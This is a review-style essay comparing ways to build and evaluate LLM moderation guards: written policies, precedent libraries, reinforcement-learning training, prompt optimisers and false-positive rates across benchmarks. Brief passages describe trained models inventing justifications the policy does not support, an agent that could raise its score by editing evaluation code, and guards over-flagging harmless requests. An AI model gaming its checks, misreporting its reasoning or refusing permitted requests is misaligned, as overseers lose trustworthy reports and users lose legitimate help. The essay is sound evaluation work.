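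Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, got a better result from similar precedents. They used 3,689 of the same posts, with captions in place of images, and tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability instead of free text. For each post, they gave Jev the five most similar posts with their human labels, whether safe or unsafe. Accuracy rose from 84.0% with no guidance to 86.7% with the precedents. This supports the explanation above, though the model was different and the experiment didn't compare precedents with written rules.

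One experiment tested rules and precedents together on comments from six Reddit communities. With the community's rules alone, Jev identified the broken rule in 37.1% of violating comments. Adding five precedents from the same community raised this to 62.3%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 32%. In a separate test that took precedents only from the training data, the gain was smaller, from 35.3% to 43.9%.

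Precedents affected Laya, a second model of the same type, differently. On a set of tweets, they made it flag far more often, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 52.9%. An operator who adds precedents should therefore check whether the guard separates violations from acceptable items better or just flags more of everything.

### Deciding by precedent alone

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, go further and remove the policy text from the decision. They built their system at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. It handles a new post in five steps:

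1. A model called NoteCap extracts the suspicious passages word for word and adds a short statement of the post's main claim, its topic and its type of expression. The team trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts and then froze it.
2. A second frozen model turns this summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places posts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system retrieves the 16 nearest precedents from a library of 40,000.
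4. Each precedent has its own similarity threshold, and votes for its label only if the new post is at least that similar to it.
5. The label with the most votes wins. Average similarity breaks ties, and a post for which no precedent can vote goes to a person.

If seven of the 16 precedents meet their thresholds, and four of those are labelled "safe" and three "medium risk", the post passes. The team sets each threshold by checking how it affects recall on violating posts and the FPR on safe ones. A precedent whose risk is only implied gets a higher threshold, so that its label counts only for close matches.

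When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected precedents and relabel them, leaving the models and embeddings unchanged. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four risk levels. The revised policy added four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of a single individual, and changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

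The comparison included Class-RAG, a fine-tuned classifier that also uses retrieved examples. Precision and recall below are averages over the four risk levels, and the last column shows the share of safe posts that each system did not classify as safe.

| Method | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after | Safe posts not passed, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written policy in the prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% | 45.5% → 44.7% |
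| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% | 15.0% → 32.5% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% | 14.7% → 30.7% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% | 11.7% → 12.0% |

CaseLaw's stability is impressive, but the comparison favours it. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels. If they didn't, the table mostly compares a system that had the new labels with one that had the old ones. The update also required new labels for about 8,000 of the 40,000 precedents, if the changed posts were spread evenly. The benchmark already contained those labels, but a real platform would have to find the affected precedents and pay moderators to review them.

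The system is weakest on posts unlike any precedent, which it sends to a person. That is sensible, but the paper does not report how often it happens. Because the paper counts these referrals as misses, they can make up at most 11.7% of safe posts and 9.9% of high-risk posts under the original policy. But those posts came from the same collection as the precedent library. A new slang term or a sudden controversy could send many more posts to reviewers, or cause the system to match posts to precedents that look similar but raise a different issue.

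### Training on the policy and the content together

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three moderation tasks at Meta. Each prompt contains the policy and the content, as it would for a policy-following guard, but the researchers also used labelled items to train the model.

For each item, the model writes a group of answers, each with reasoning and a verdict. A reward function scores them, and training makes an answer more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. The adjustment depends on

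advantage = (answer's reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The reward has four equally weighted parts: whether the verdict matches the label, whether the answer has the right format, whether the reasoning falls within a target length, and whether the reasoning applies the policy properly. The team used another LLM or human annotations to judge the last part.

Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained with standard supervised fine-tuning to reproduce tens of thousands of labelled answers. On one task, Liu and colleagues sampled six answers from the model for each item and kept only the items where the answers disagreed. Training on those 61 items gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for the full set of 677. Finding such disagreements requires no labels, so a team could use them to decide which items to send to experts first.

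That would save a lot of time. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred items, and training expert reviewers then takes about two months. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several more months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold.

Adding rewards for length and sound reasoning to those for correct, well-formatted verdicts also raised the F1 of Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, from 0.49 to 0.61 on the same task. Precision was still only 0.54, and the confidence intervals for the two F1 scores overlap. The paper doesn't explain why the same model scored 0.61 on this task in one comparison and 0.88 in another.

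Liu and colleagues report that when the reward depended mainly on the final verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it did little more than guess a label. Factual errors appeared to fall only because shorter explanations contain fewer claims to get wrong. Models first trained with supervised fine-tuning still wrote neatly formatted explanations, but they invented justifications that the policy did not support. A reviewer reading such a model's log could therefore find a correct verdict with a false justification.

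Training also made thresholds less useful. The model had usually reached a conclusion in its reasoning before it produced a label, so its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. The team got more useful scores by having the model give a first verdict, answer some narrower questions about the evidence and then give a final verdict. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

The paper reports no false-positive rates. Nor does it test whether a trained model still follows the policy after someone edits it.

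### One false positive, three corrections

Suppose a classifier flags the post "This damn update ate three hours of my work. Absolute garbage." as rude, but the policy's author meant to forbid only insults aimed at people. Written rules, labelled precedents and training would each correct this error differently.

| Route | Correction | What else it might change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written rule | Add an exception: "Crude language about a thing or situation is safe unless it also attacks a person or group." | "Her book is garbage, like everything she does" might now pass as a comment about a book. |
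| Precedents | Relabel any precedent that voted wrongly, or add this post as a safe one. | "You're absolute garbage, you wasted three hours of my time" might pick up votes for "safe". |
| Training | Add labelled complaints about things and labelled insults to people, then retrain. | Verdicts under unrelated rules might change, and the old threshold might no longer suit the new scores. |

The rule edit is the easiest to inspect, because anyone can read the exception and argue about it. But it applies to every post, and a new sentence in the policy can change verdicts on unrelated posts. The author should rerun the reference set and check every verdict that changed, including those on real insults.

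Adding a precedent has a more local effect, sometimes too local to fix the problem. If five precedents voted "rude" and two voted "safe", one more safe vote makes it 5 to 3 and the post stays blocked. Adding a dozen near-copies would win the vote, but would also crowd out other precedents nearby. When Lu and colleagues filled 75% of their library with near-duplicates, F1 averaged over the four risk levels fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. Raising the thresholds of the five "rude" precedents could also unblock the post, but would stop them from voting on some real insults.

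Retraining makes little sense for one post, but it becomes reasonable when reviewers find hundreds of similar errors and the policy already states the right rule. If the policy has no exception for complaints about things, its author should add one before retraining. Otherwise, training on the new labels rewards the model for contradicting the policy and may encourage the invented justifications that Liu and colleagues found.

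### Which route suits which conditions

When labels are scarce, written rules are the best place to start, since the author needs labels only to test them. A library of precedents needs many more. CaseLaw's average F1 was 64.0% with 1,000 precedents and reached 83.8% only with 40,000. Reinforcement learning can work with a few hundred expert labels, but it is sensitive to its settings. On one of Meta's tasks, increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision from 18% to 81%, so a badly configured run could make the method look useless. A developer can also generate training examples from the written rules, as Anthropic does for its guards.

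Written rules and labelled precedents can both accommodate frequent policy changes without retraining. Rules suit a change that the policy's author can state clearly, provided that the guard responds to edits. The case for precedents is stronger where moderators agree on individual posts but struggle to put the boundary into words. CaseLaw is the only one of these studies that measured performance before and after a policy change, and its result depends on thousands of relabelling decisions being made quickly and accurately.

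Long example prompts are hard to justify at high volume. Gemma 4 processed about 61 posts with text and images per minute with the label definitions alone, about 49 with the full written policy and about ten with prototypical examples. Judging the 4,000 Bluesky posts with GPT-5.6 Terra cost $63 with the full policy and $2,001 with prototypical examples, for almost the same F1 on random posts. CaseLaw avoids an LLM call for the verdict but still runs NoteCap on every post, and Lu and colleagues give no figures for speed or cost. A small trained model should be cheaper to run than a frontier model, but the saving shrinks if it writes out its reasoning or samples several answers to get a usable score.

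The headline results don't show which route is best because they aren't directly comparable. Majumdar and colleagues report F1 on traffic where violations are rare, Lu and colleagues average over four risk levels, and Liu and colleagues often report recall at 90% precision on tasks they do not identify. "Examples" can mean about a hundred posts in a prompt or 40,000 in a voting library. Lu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by testing all three routes on the same posts. However, their written-rules baseline is a single model, Qwen3.5-35B, and its score of about 50% may reflect that model or its prompt more than the use of written rules. Gemini and Gemma did far better with written rules on Bluesky, but their task was easier, with only two possible answers.

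## Building the test set and the policy together

A team that starts with written rules still needs labelled items to test them. It can't finish either the rules or the labels first, because people use the rules to label the items and find gaps in the rules as they label.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) set out an early procedure for doing both with a language model:

1. Policy experts write a guideline, choose a small number of examples and label them.
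2. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts examine the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, and clarify the policy where the wording caused confusion.

They repeat the last two steps until they are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI claimed that this cut policy development time from months to hours, but gave no error rates. The procedure has no held-out set, so the experts judge their success on the same examples that prompted their edits. It also changes only the policy, although a disagreement can just as easily come from a bad label.

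### Sixteen people revise a moderation prompt

In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) tested whether people write better policies when they get help building the test set. They first interviewed five practitioners, whose usual methods were informal. One team settled on its prompt after sessions in which three developers typed in about 100 queries and checked the logs. Another could arrange human review only about once a month.

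Their tool generates comments that the current prompt will probably handle badly. When the user marks a verdict as wrong, the tool has the user give a reason and creates three similar comments, so that the user can check whether the reason applies to them too. It then suggests a revised prompt, runs it on every saved comment, and shows the old and new verdicts side by side.

Sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea, each worked on one moderation prompt with this tool and another with a plain editor, with up to ten minutes for each. One prompt was for a campus forum and the other for restaurant reviews. Lee and Kahng balanced the order and the pairings of tool and topic across participants. The plain editor could store test comments, but participants had to invent them. Afterwards, each participant labelled 20 real comments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small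 Google model, classified the same comments using the participant's prompt.

| | Full tool | Plain editor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 against the participant's own labels | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Average number of test comments | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Test comments that exposed an error | 51.9% | 26.7% |
| Average prompt length | 111 words | 81 words |
| Prompts with concrete examples | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Prompts with explicit exceptions or limits | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
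| Average number of versions saved | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The difference in F1 was statistically significant (p = 0.024). With the plain editor, four participants' final revised prompts did not change any verdict on the 20 comments.

This is encouraging but modest evidence. Only three of the 20 comments were clear violations and eight were deliberately borderline, so a few verdicts could change a participant's F1 substantially. Lee and Kahng don't report false-positive rates. Participants also labelled the comments after revising their prompts, so the tool may have changed their opinions as well as their prompts.

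The experiment can't show which feature helped, because the plain editor lacked all of them. A simulation with four artificial moderators, each following fixed rules, gives a partial answer. One revision raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2% when the process included reasons and similar cases, but only to 42.8% without them. After eight rounds, accuracy was still about 59%, which is poor for a yes-or-no decision.

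### Criteria drift

People's idea of a correct verdict can change while they are labelling, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They observed it in nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for the output of a language model that extracted well-known people and other entities from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the model's answers, but they worked out those criteria by grading.

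Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, while others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Several realised they had to change earlier grades. One participant twice gave an answer a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, which can keep an outdated standard in a test set.

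The study was small and did not involve moderation, so it shows that drift happens but not how often. Lee and Kahng's participants described something similar. Twelve of the 16 agreed or strongly agreed that the full tool had clarified their policy decisions, while six said the same of the plain editor.

Labels need to be checked again after the policy changes. Suppose the shoe shop decides that vouchers count as refunds after all, so replies that promise a voucher without approval become violations. If the old labels stay in the test set, the guard's correct flags will count as false positives, and the next edit may undo the shop's decision. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest guards against this by tying every label to a fixed version of the policy and publishing each edition of its expert-labelled "golden set"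 as a separate, unchangeable dataset.

In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) found that putting off labelling until the policy has settled works badly. They asked 20 people to refine a prompt for rating the sentiment of tweets, without labelling any tweets beforehand. After at least four rounds, only nine had improved the model's accuracy, measured against labels that the participants gave at the end. He and colleagues recommend starting with at least a small labelled set. Because of criteria drift, the set's owner should expect to correct its labels.

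### The loop step by step

The following procedure combines these findings with ordinary software testing.

1. **Draw items.** Use real records where they exist, and add constructed cases near the boundary. Put some items aside as the held-out set and don't look at them. Keep near-copies on the same side of the split. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) does this by assigning all questions from the same source article to the same set. For a guard, replies from one conversation belong together, as do all the variations generated from one failure.
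2. **Label blind.** Have at least two people label each item without seeing the guard's verdict or each other's answers. Let them answer "unclear", because Lee and Kahng's participants struggled when they had to call a borderline verdict correct or incorrect.
3. **Run the guard.** Record the verdict and the rule it cites. Repeat the run if the guard sometimes gives different verdicts on identical input.
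4. **Sort each disagreement by cause.** The guard, the policy or the label may be at fault. Agreement between the people who labelled the items helps to tell which. Tian and colleagues treat low agreement as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor training. If people agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding.
5. **Make one edit.** Correct any bad labels, then change one rule or definition. After several simultaneous edits, nobody can tell which one changed a verdict.
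6. **Rerun every earlier case.** Include the cases that the guard already got right. Programmers call these regression tests, because they show whether a repair has broken something that used to work. Read every item whose verdict changed, and check whether the edit has made any old label wrong.
7. **Add the new failures and some fresh items, then repeat from step 2.** Stop when both error rates are low enough, or when further edits only exchange one kind of error for the other.
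8. **Run the held-out set once.** If the result leads to another edit, those items have become part of the tuning material, and the next final check needs new ones.

For step 4, *CoPE* (2025) describes a way to find ambiguous wording. Its team had a language model label the same items under two policy wordings meant to be equivalent, then reviewed only the items whose labels differed. This saves a lot of reading, but it misses errors that both wordings produce.

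### Five false positives fixed, two violations missed

Suppose the shoe shop tests its refund policy on 200 replies, 40 of them violations and 160 acceptable. The guard wrongly flags 12 acceptable replies and misses four violations. Five of the false positives resemble this one: "If billing approves it, you'll have your money within five days." The shop wants to allow such replies, but the policy defines a promise as a statement that the customer will receive a refund, "even if the customer must do something first".

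The author adds a sentence to the definition: "A statement is not a promise if the refund still depends on something." All five replies now pass. Two violations that the guard used to catch also pass, including "As long as the shoes reach us by Friday, you'll get your money back." That refund depends on when the shoes arrive, so the new sentence exempts it, contradicting the older clause.

The regression tests reveal the problem, so the author narrows the sentence to "A statement is not a promise if the refund still depends on the billing team's decision." In this invented example, the guard then catches the two violations again and still allows the five acceptable replies.

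| | Before | Broad edit | Narrow edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positives (of 160) | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Missed violations (of 40) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| FPR | 7.5% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Recall | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| Lower of recall and 1 − FPR | 90% | 85% | 90% |

A team that watched only accuracy would have kept the broad edit, and that might have been the right choice if no better wording existed. If the error rates stayed the same and one reply in 100 were a violation, the broad edit would prevent about 309 false flags in 10,000 replies but let through five more unauthorised promises. That trade is good only if the delayed replies would harm the shop more than the extra promises would.

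Seven changed verdicts are weak statistical evidence. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, at least five of the seven would be improvements 23% of the time. Reading the seven replies is more informative because it shows why the verdicts changed and suggests the narrower wording.

### Letting a model rewrite the policy

A language model can also propose the edits. Programs called prompt optimisers generate new wordings, score them on labelled items and keep the best. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) explains that the optimiser GEPA shows a model the current instructions with recent failures and feedback, and asks for a revision. MIPROv2 searches over both instructions and worked examples, using a statistical model to choose which combinations to try. ProTeGi has a model write a criticism of the prompt's errors, then revises the prompt to address it.

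In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) compared the three on guard prompts, along with their own method, CRISP, which lets the operator limit the share of violations missed. The guard was GPT-5.4-mini, and its three tasks were to detect instructions hidden in outside documents, leaks of a chatbot's confidential instructions, and disclosures of personal data. Each cell gives the share of violations missed, then the FPR.

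| Prompt | Hidden instructions | Leaked instructions | Personal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting prompt | 38% / 7% | 17% / 62% | 52% / 0% |
| ProTeGi | 15% / 22% | 15% / 22% | 13% / 7% |
| GEPA | 40% / 5% | 17% / 42% | 12% / 5% |
| MIPROv2 | 21% / 12% | 6% / 35% | 13% / 3% |
| CRISP, limit of 30% missed | 18% / 11% | 8% / 40% | 22% / 4% |

All three existing optimisers helped on personal data, where the starting prompt missed half the violations. On hidden instructions, ProTeGi reduced the misses from 38% to 15% but tripled the FPR, while GEPA changed little. They had the same starting prompt and the same goal, to maximise average accuracy, and still arrived at very different balances between the two errors. An operator who cares about that balance has to build it into the goal. (The results on leaked instructions are rough, because the test had only 40 acceptable replies.)

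CRISP loosens prompts that meet the limit by showing the rewriting model up to three acceptable items that the guard wrongly blocked. It tightens prompts that exceed the limit by showing missed violations instead. With a limit of 20% on the hidden-instructions task, the share of acceptable items that passed rose from 50% after one round to 83% after ten, and the next 30 rounds did not improve it. However, CRISP puts no limit on the FPR, which was 40% for leaked instructions.

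In *MAS-Guard* (2026), by contrast, an AI agent rewrites guard prompts to raise balanced accuracy (the average of recall and 1 − FPR) while keeping the FPR at or below 1%. The agent can read the logs and failed cases but can't change the evaluation code. This restriction matters because an agent that could change the code could raise the score without improving the guard.

Daystrom, an open-source tool, automates the whole loop for a hosted guard called AIRS. Its *Metrics & Evaluation* documentation defines the main target, "coverage", as the lower of the true-positive rate (recall) and the true-negative rate (1 − FPR). A guard that catches every violation but blocks half of the acceptable prompts therefore scores only 0.5. In the shoe shop example, the broad edit scores better on accuracy but would score worse on coverage.

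In each round, a language model writes equal numbers of violating and acceptable prompts, with the acceptable ones close to the forbidden topic. For a guard that blocks discussion of weapons, an acceptable prompt might be a question about kitchen knives. From the second round on, Daystrom also carries over the previous round's errors and retests prompts that the guard classified correctly. The model looks for patterns in the errors and suggests changes to the topic's description or examples. By default, the process stops at 90% coverage or after 20 rounds.

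The regression tests are a good feature, but the model that writes the prompts also decides the correct verdicts. A score of 90% therefore measures agreement with the model's interpretation of the topic, which may differ from the policy author's. Someone who knows the intended policy should label a sample of the generated prompts before trusting the score. Daystrom also returns the version with the highest coverage, but the tests differ between rounds, so a version may score highest because its tests were easier.

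*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects more broadly to relying on rules in a prompt. Moderation also involves deliberation, appeals and interpreting a community's values, and the paper argues that AI can only look backward. This is a stronger argument against letting a model decide the labels than against letting it suggest clearer wording for a decision people have already made.

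### Why a balanced test says little about live precision

A guard that just reaches Daystrom's target, with 90% recall and a 10% FPR, has 90% precision on a balanced test set. If only 100 of 10,000 live prompts are violations and both rates stay the same, precision drops to 8.3%.

That could be too pessimistic, because the acceptable test prompts were deliberately difficult and most live prompts have nothing to do with the forbidden topic. If only 2% of acceptable live prompts come near the topic, and the guard wrongly flags 10% of those and no other acceptable prompts, it raises about 20 false flags and its precision is 82%. The same test score fits both figures, so the operator has to measure the FPR on ordinary traffic.

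In Lee and Kahng's simulation, about 64% of the comments their tool generated to find errors exposed one, compared with 3% of the typical comments written by a model. The tool's comments are much more useful for deciding what to edit, but their error rate doesn't estimate how often errors will affect real users.

Pinterest uses separate data for comparing prompts and for estimating how much violating content users see. Tian and colleagues deliberately include extra rare and difficult content in the golden set that engineers use to compare prompts, and they measure how far its mix of content differs from live traffic. For the estimates, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's error rates on random subsamples of content that users viewed.

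Because violating content is uncommon, Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts for the lowest false-positive rate that still meets a minimum recall. According to Pinterest's experts, most of the false positives are borderline under the policy, and few are harmless. The team uses the borderline items to tighten the prompts.

### How repeated tuning overfits the test set

A test set gives a less reliable estimate of accuracy each time a team uses its results to edit the policy. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a policy, all of them exactly 90% accurate, and tests each on 100 items. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 95% by luck. Real versions of one policy share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the highest score is still likely to be too high.

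Overfitting can also be visible in the policy's text. An author who fixes one failure at a time may end up with a list of exceptions that each match a single test item, such as "replies that mention five days are safe". The guard then passes the regression tests but fails on a reply that mentions a week. For this reason, Jawad and colleagues instruct their model to keep the prompt small when rewriting it. A good way to catch the problem is to write new test items that apply the same principle in different words.

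Jawad and colleagues also offer a statistical correction for choosing the best of several versions. They divide the labelled items into three parts: 20% for rewriting prompts, 60% for deciding which prompts meet the limit, and 20% for the final test. If a prompt misses k of m violations, they calculate an upper bound q on its true miss rate from

P(Binomial(m, q) ≤ k) = β

Here β is the accepted probability that the bound is too low. A prompt qualifies if q is no higher than the operator's limit. When N prompts written beforehand are compared, β is divided by N, because each extra prompt gives a bad one another opportunity to qualify by chance.

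One of the datasets has 149 violations for this check. With a limit of 10% and β = 0.10, a single prompt could miss nine of them and still qualify. If 20 prompts are compared, each can miss only five. In four of 12 settings, none of the 20 prompts qualified.

This correction isn't enough when results from the checking set influence the next edit, as they do in the loop above. CRISP limits how much information from that set reaches the rewriting process. It first estimates the miss rate on the training items, then compares the estimate with the checking set and reports either that the estimate holds or a rounded figure. It stops the search after too many failed checks. In 50 repetitions with the data divided differently and a limit of 20%, 49 searches found a qualifying prompt, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on the final test. The guarantee holds only while new items resemble the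 old ones, so a change in users or in the model behind the guard would require a new check.

The same formula can bound the FPR if acceptable items replace violations. To show with 90% confidence that a guard's FPR is at most 1%, a team needs at least 230 acceptable held-out items, and the guard must flag none of them. If the team uses those items to choose among 20 versions, it needs 528. Showing that a single version has an FPR of at most 0.1% takes 2,302 acceptable items, with none flagged.

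## Guard models on public benchmarks and on ordinary traffic

Few teams have thousands of labelled acceptable items when they choose a guard model, so many start from published error rates. These rates usually come from public benchmarks, and a good benchmark score is a poor predictor of how often the model will interrupt ordinary users.

### The same guards on four sets of harmless text

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, ran the same guards on over-refusal benchmarks, which consist of harmless requests that look harmful, and on more ordinary text. PGuard is a family of guards from Alibaba. It reads the internal activity of the model it protects, so it doesn't need a second large model to process the text again. The comparison covers six versions of PGuard and nine other guards, on four sets of text:

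- XSTest is written by hand. Its 250 safe prompts contain words that often appear in harmful requests, as in "How do I kill a frozen program?", and another 200 prompts are unsafe, for contrast.
- OR-Bench is written by language models, which rewrite harmful requests until they are harmless but still look suspicious.
- Alpaca consists of everyday instructions that an OpenAI model generated in 2023 to train a chatbot at Stanford.
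- WildChat consists of real conversations between ChatGPT and its users.

Lin and colleagues treat the last two as real-world benign traffic, although a model wrote the Alpaca instructions. Each cell below gives the percentages of prompts and answers flagged, in that order. The PGuard rows show one of its three designs on two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
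| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 1.07 / 0.38 | 8.64 / 0.24 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 5.47 / 1.43 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.65 / 0.71 | 0.30 / 1.25 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 10.32 / 4.16 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.88 / 1.81 | 7.71 / 1.44 | 0.43 / 0.46 | 13.02 / 3.94 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.82 / 21.75 | 8.72 / 1.01 | 0.55 / 1.15 | 14.98 / 10.42 |
| NExT-Guard | 18.51 / 58.40 | 16.24 / 29.87 | 0.16 / 0.43 | 5.42 / 8.10 |
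| GradSafe (prompts only) | 14.89 | 5.93 | 0.14 | 1.45 |
| PGuard on Qwen3-8B | 10.06 / 2.43 | 2.18 / 6.52 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 7.43 / 4.43 |
| PGuard on Qwen3.5-9B | 14.49 / 1.38 | 12.77 / 7.02 | 0.37 / 0.14 | 7.14 / 5.16 |

Every guard in the table did well on Alpaca, but WildChat was harder. The paper summarizes results on ordinary traffic by averaging the two flag rates, and this average doesn't represent either dataset well. For example, PGuard on Qwen3-8B averaged 3.83% on prompts, but it flagged about 1 in 400 Alpaca prompts and 1 in 13 WildChat prompts.

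The over-refusal benchmarks did not predict the WildChat results either. Of the 14 guards that judge prompts, YuFeng-XGuard had the lowest average over-refusal rate but the third-highest rate on WildChat. NExT-Guard had the second-highest over-refusal rate and the second-lowest rate on WildChat. The rank correlation between the two rates across all 14 guards is about −0.4. Fourteen guards, six of them versions of PGuard, are too few to show that the order really reverses, but the result gives a buyer no reason to choose a guard by its over-refusal score. The two PGuard rows also differ by a factor of six in their OR-Bench rates on prompts, while their WildChat rates are almost equal.

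Most guards flagged fewer answers than prompts, probably because the answer clarifies an ambiguous prompt. For example, a reply explaining how to close a frozen program makes it clear that the prompt wasn't about violence. PolyGuard was an exception on XSTest, where it flagged 3.82% of prompts and 21.75% of answers.

### Whether the traffic was harmless

Six of the 14 guards flagged a larger share of WildChat prompts than of over-refusal prompts, even though the over-refusal prompts were designed to cause false flags. The most likely explanation is that some of the WildChat prompts were violations. Lin and colleagues call the traffic benign, but they don't describe any filtering or labelling to ensure that it was.

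They report an "interception rate", which is the share of all items that the guard flags. It equals the FPR only if every item is acceptable. Otherwise, with b for the base rate,

interception rate = b × recall + (1 − b) × FPR

PGuard flags 7.43% of WildChat prompts. Assuming a recall of 90%, its FPR is 7.43% if none of the WildChat prompts are violations, about 3.1% if 5% are, and 0.25% if 8% are. The published figure is therefore compatible with both a guard that would constantly annoy users and one that few would notice.

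Judging guards by their interception rate also penalises those that catch more harmful prompts. GradSafe flagged the fewest WildChat prompts (1.45%), but this may be because it misses many harmful ones. Its average F1 on prompts about cyberattacks and dangerous science was 0.44, the lowest of all the guards.

Wu and colleagues were more careful in *TRACE*, using only WildChat prompts that the dataset's creators had labelled safe and having their panel of three LLMs label them again. PolyGuard-8B flagged 9.11% of the safe prompts. Lin and colleagues appear to have tested the same guard, which flagged 14.98% of their WildChat sample. A lower rate in *TRACE* would be expected if the unfiltered traffic contained violations, but the two samples also differ in other ways. Even a rate of 9% on prompts labelled safe would be too high for most products.

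An operator can estimate a guard's false-positive rate (FPR) on its own traffic by reviewing a random sample of the flags. Suppose a guard flags 743 of 10,000 prompts, and reviewers find that 120 of 200 sampled flags are real violations. About 297 of the 743 flags are then false, which gives an FPR of roughly 3.1%. Missed violations hardly affect this figure as long as they are a small share of the traffic.

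### Which guards lean towards false alarms

In the tests by Wu and colleagues, both sizes of Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 2 had much higher false-positive rates than false-negative rates. Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 4, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had higher false-negative rates. PolyGuard-8B had the most even error rates on prompts, missing 9.6% of violations with an FPR of 9.1%, and YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the most even rates on answers, missing 10.6% with an FPR of 14.8%.

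These leanings partly reflect the test. Its safe prompts come from ordinary conversations, while many of its unsafe prompts are deliberately disguised, which raises miss rates. WildGuard behaved very differently in another test, reported in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), where it blocked all 100 undisguised harmful prompts. Judging by the paper's figures, it also blocked 78 of 100 acceptable prompts from the hardest part of OR-Bench and 13 of 100 from a more ordinary part. For Llama Guard 3, the corresponding numbers are 81, 10 and 1.

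With Lin and colleagues' results included, WildGuard's measured rate of flags on supposedly acceptable prompts ranges from 0.62% to 78%. Sampling error can't explain a range that wide, even though the samples of 100 are small. Zhang, Guan and colleagues don't claim that their rates on acceptable prompts apply elsewhere.

The tester's settings also affect whether a guard tends to flag too much or too little. Qwen3Guard can label an item safe, controversial or unsafe. Lin and colleagues ran it in a strict mode that counts "controversial" as unsafe, which raises both its recall and its flagging rate. An operator who lets controversial items through would see a lower flagging rate than the one in the table.

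Some false alarms come from the policy. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless question about investment products because it treated a general overview as unqualified financial advice. The test's category covers "biased, inaccurate, or reckless" advice on finance, medicine and law, and its description makes no exception for general information. A team that finds this error in its own logs should add that exception before looking for another guard model.

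Artificial Analysis says its comparison was independent, although its partner NVIDIA makes several of the guards. The firm ran each guard on 7,232 prompts and did not score answers. The prompts came from three datasets: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written items, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. The firm advises buyers to favour specificity for social platforms, consumer chat and creative tools, and recall for child safety and clinical products, where a single miss can be unacceptable.

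Its headline score weights the three sets equally, so ToxicChat supplies 70% of the prompts but only a third of the score. For a buyer worried about ordinary users, specificity on ToxicChat alone is more useful. About 93% of ToxicChat's prompts are acceptable, so its specificity is measured on some 4,700 real prompts, compared with 250 specially written ones in XSTest.

In Lin and colleagues' results, the five standalone guards that judge prompts have F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94 on XSTest but only 0.64 to 0.72 on ToxicChat. A difference in base rates could account for most of that drop. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.92 when half the items are violations, and 0.70 when 7% are.

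### One guard at two points in a robot's task

A guard's FPR can change even when the users, the tasks and the guard stay the same. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guards on a simulated household robot with GPT-4o as its planner. They gave the robot 300 safe tasks and placed Llama Guard 3 Vision, a Meta guard that can read text and pictures, at two points. It read the user's instruction before planning and the robot's planned actions after planning. At each point, they tested it with and without a picture of what the robot could see.

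| What the guard reads | FPR, text only | FPR, text and picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instruction, before planning | 2.68% | 1.67% |
| The plan, before the robot acts | 21.67% | 11.71% |

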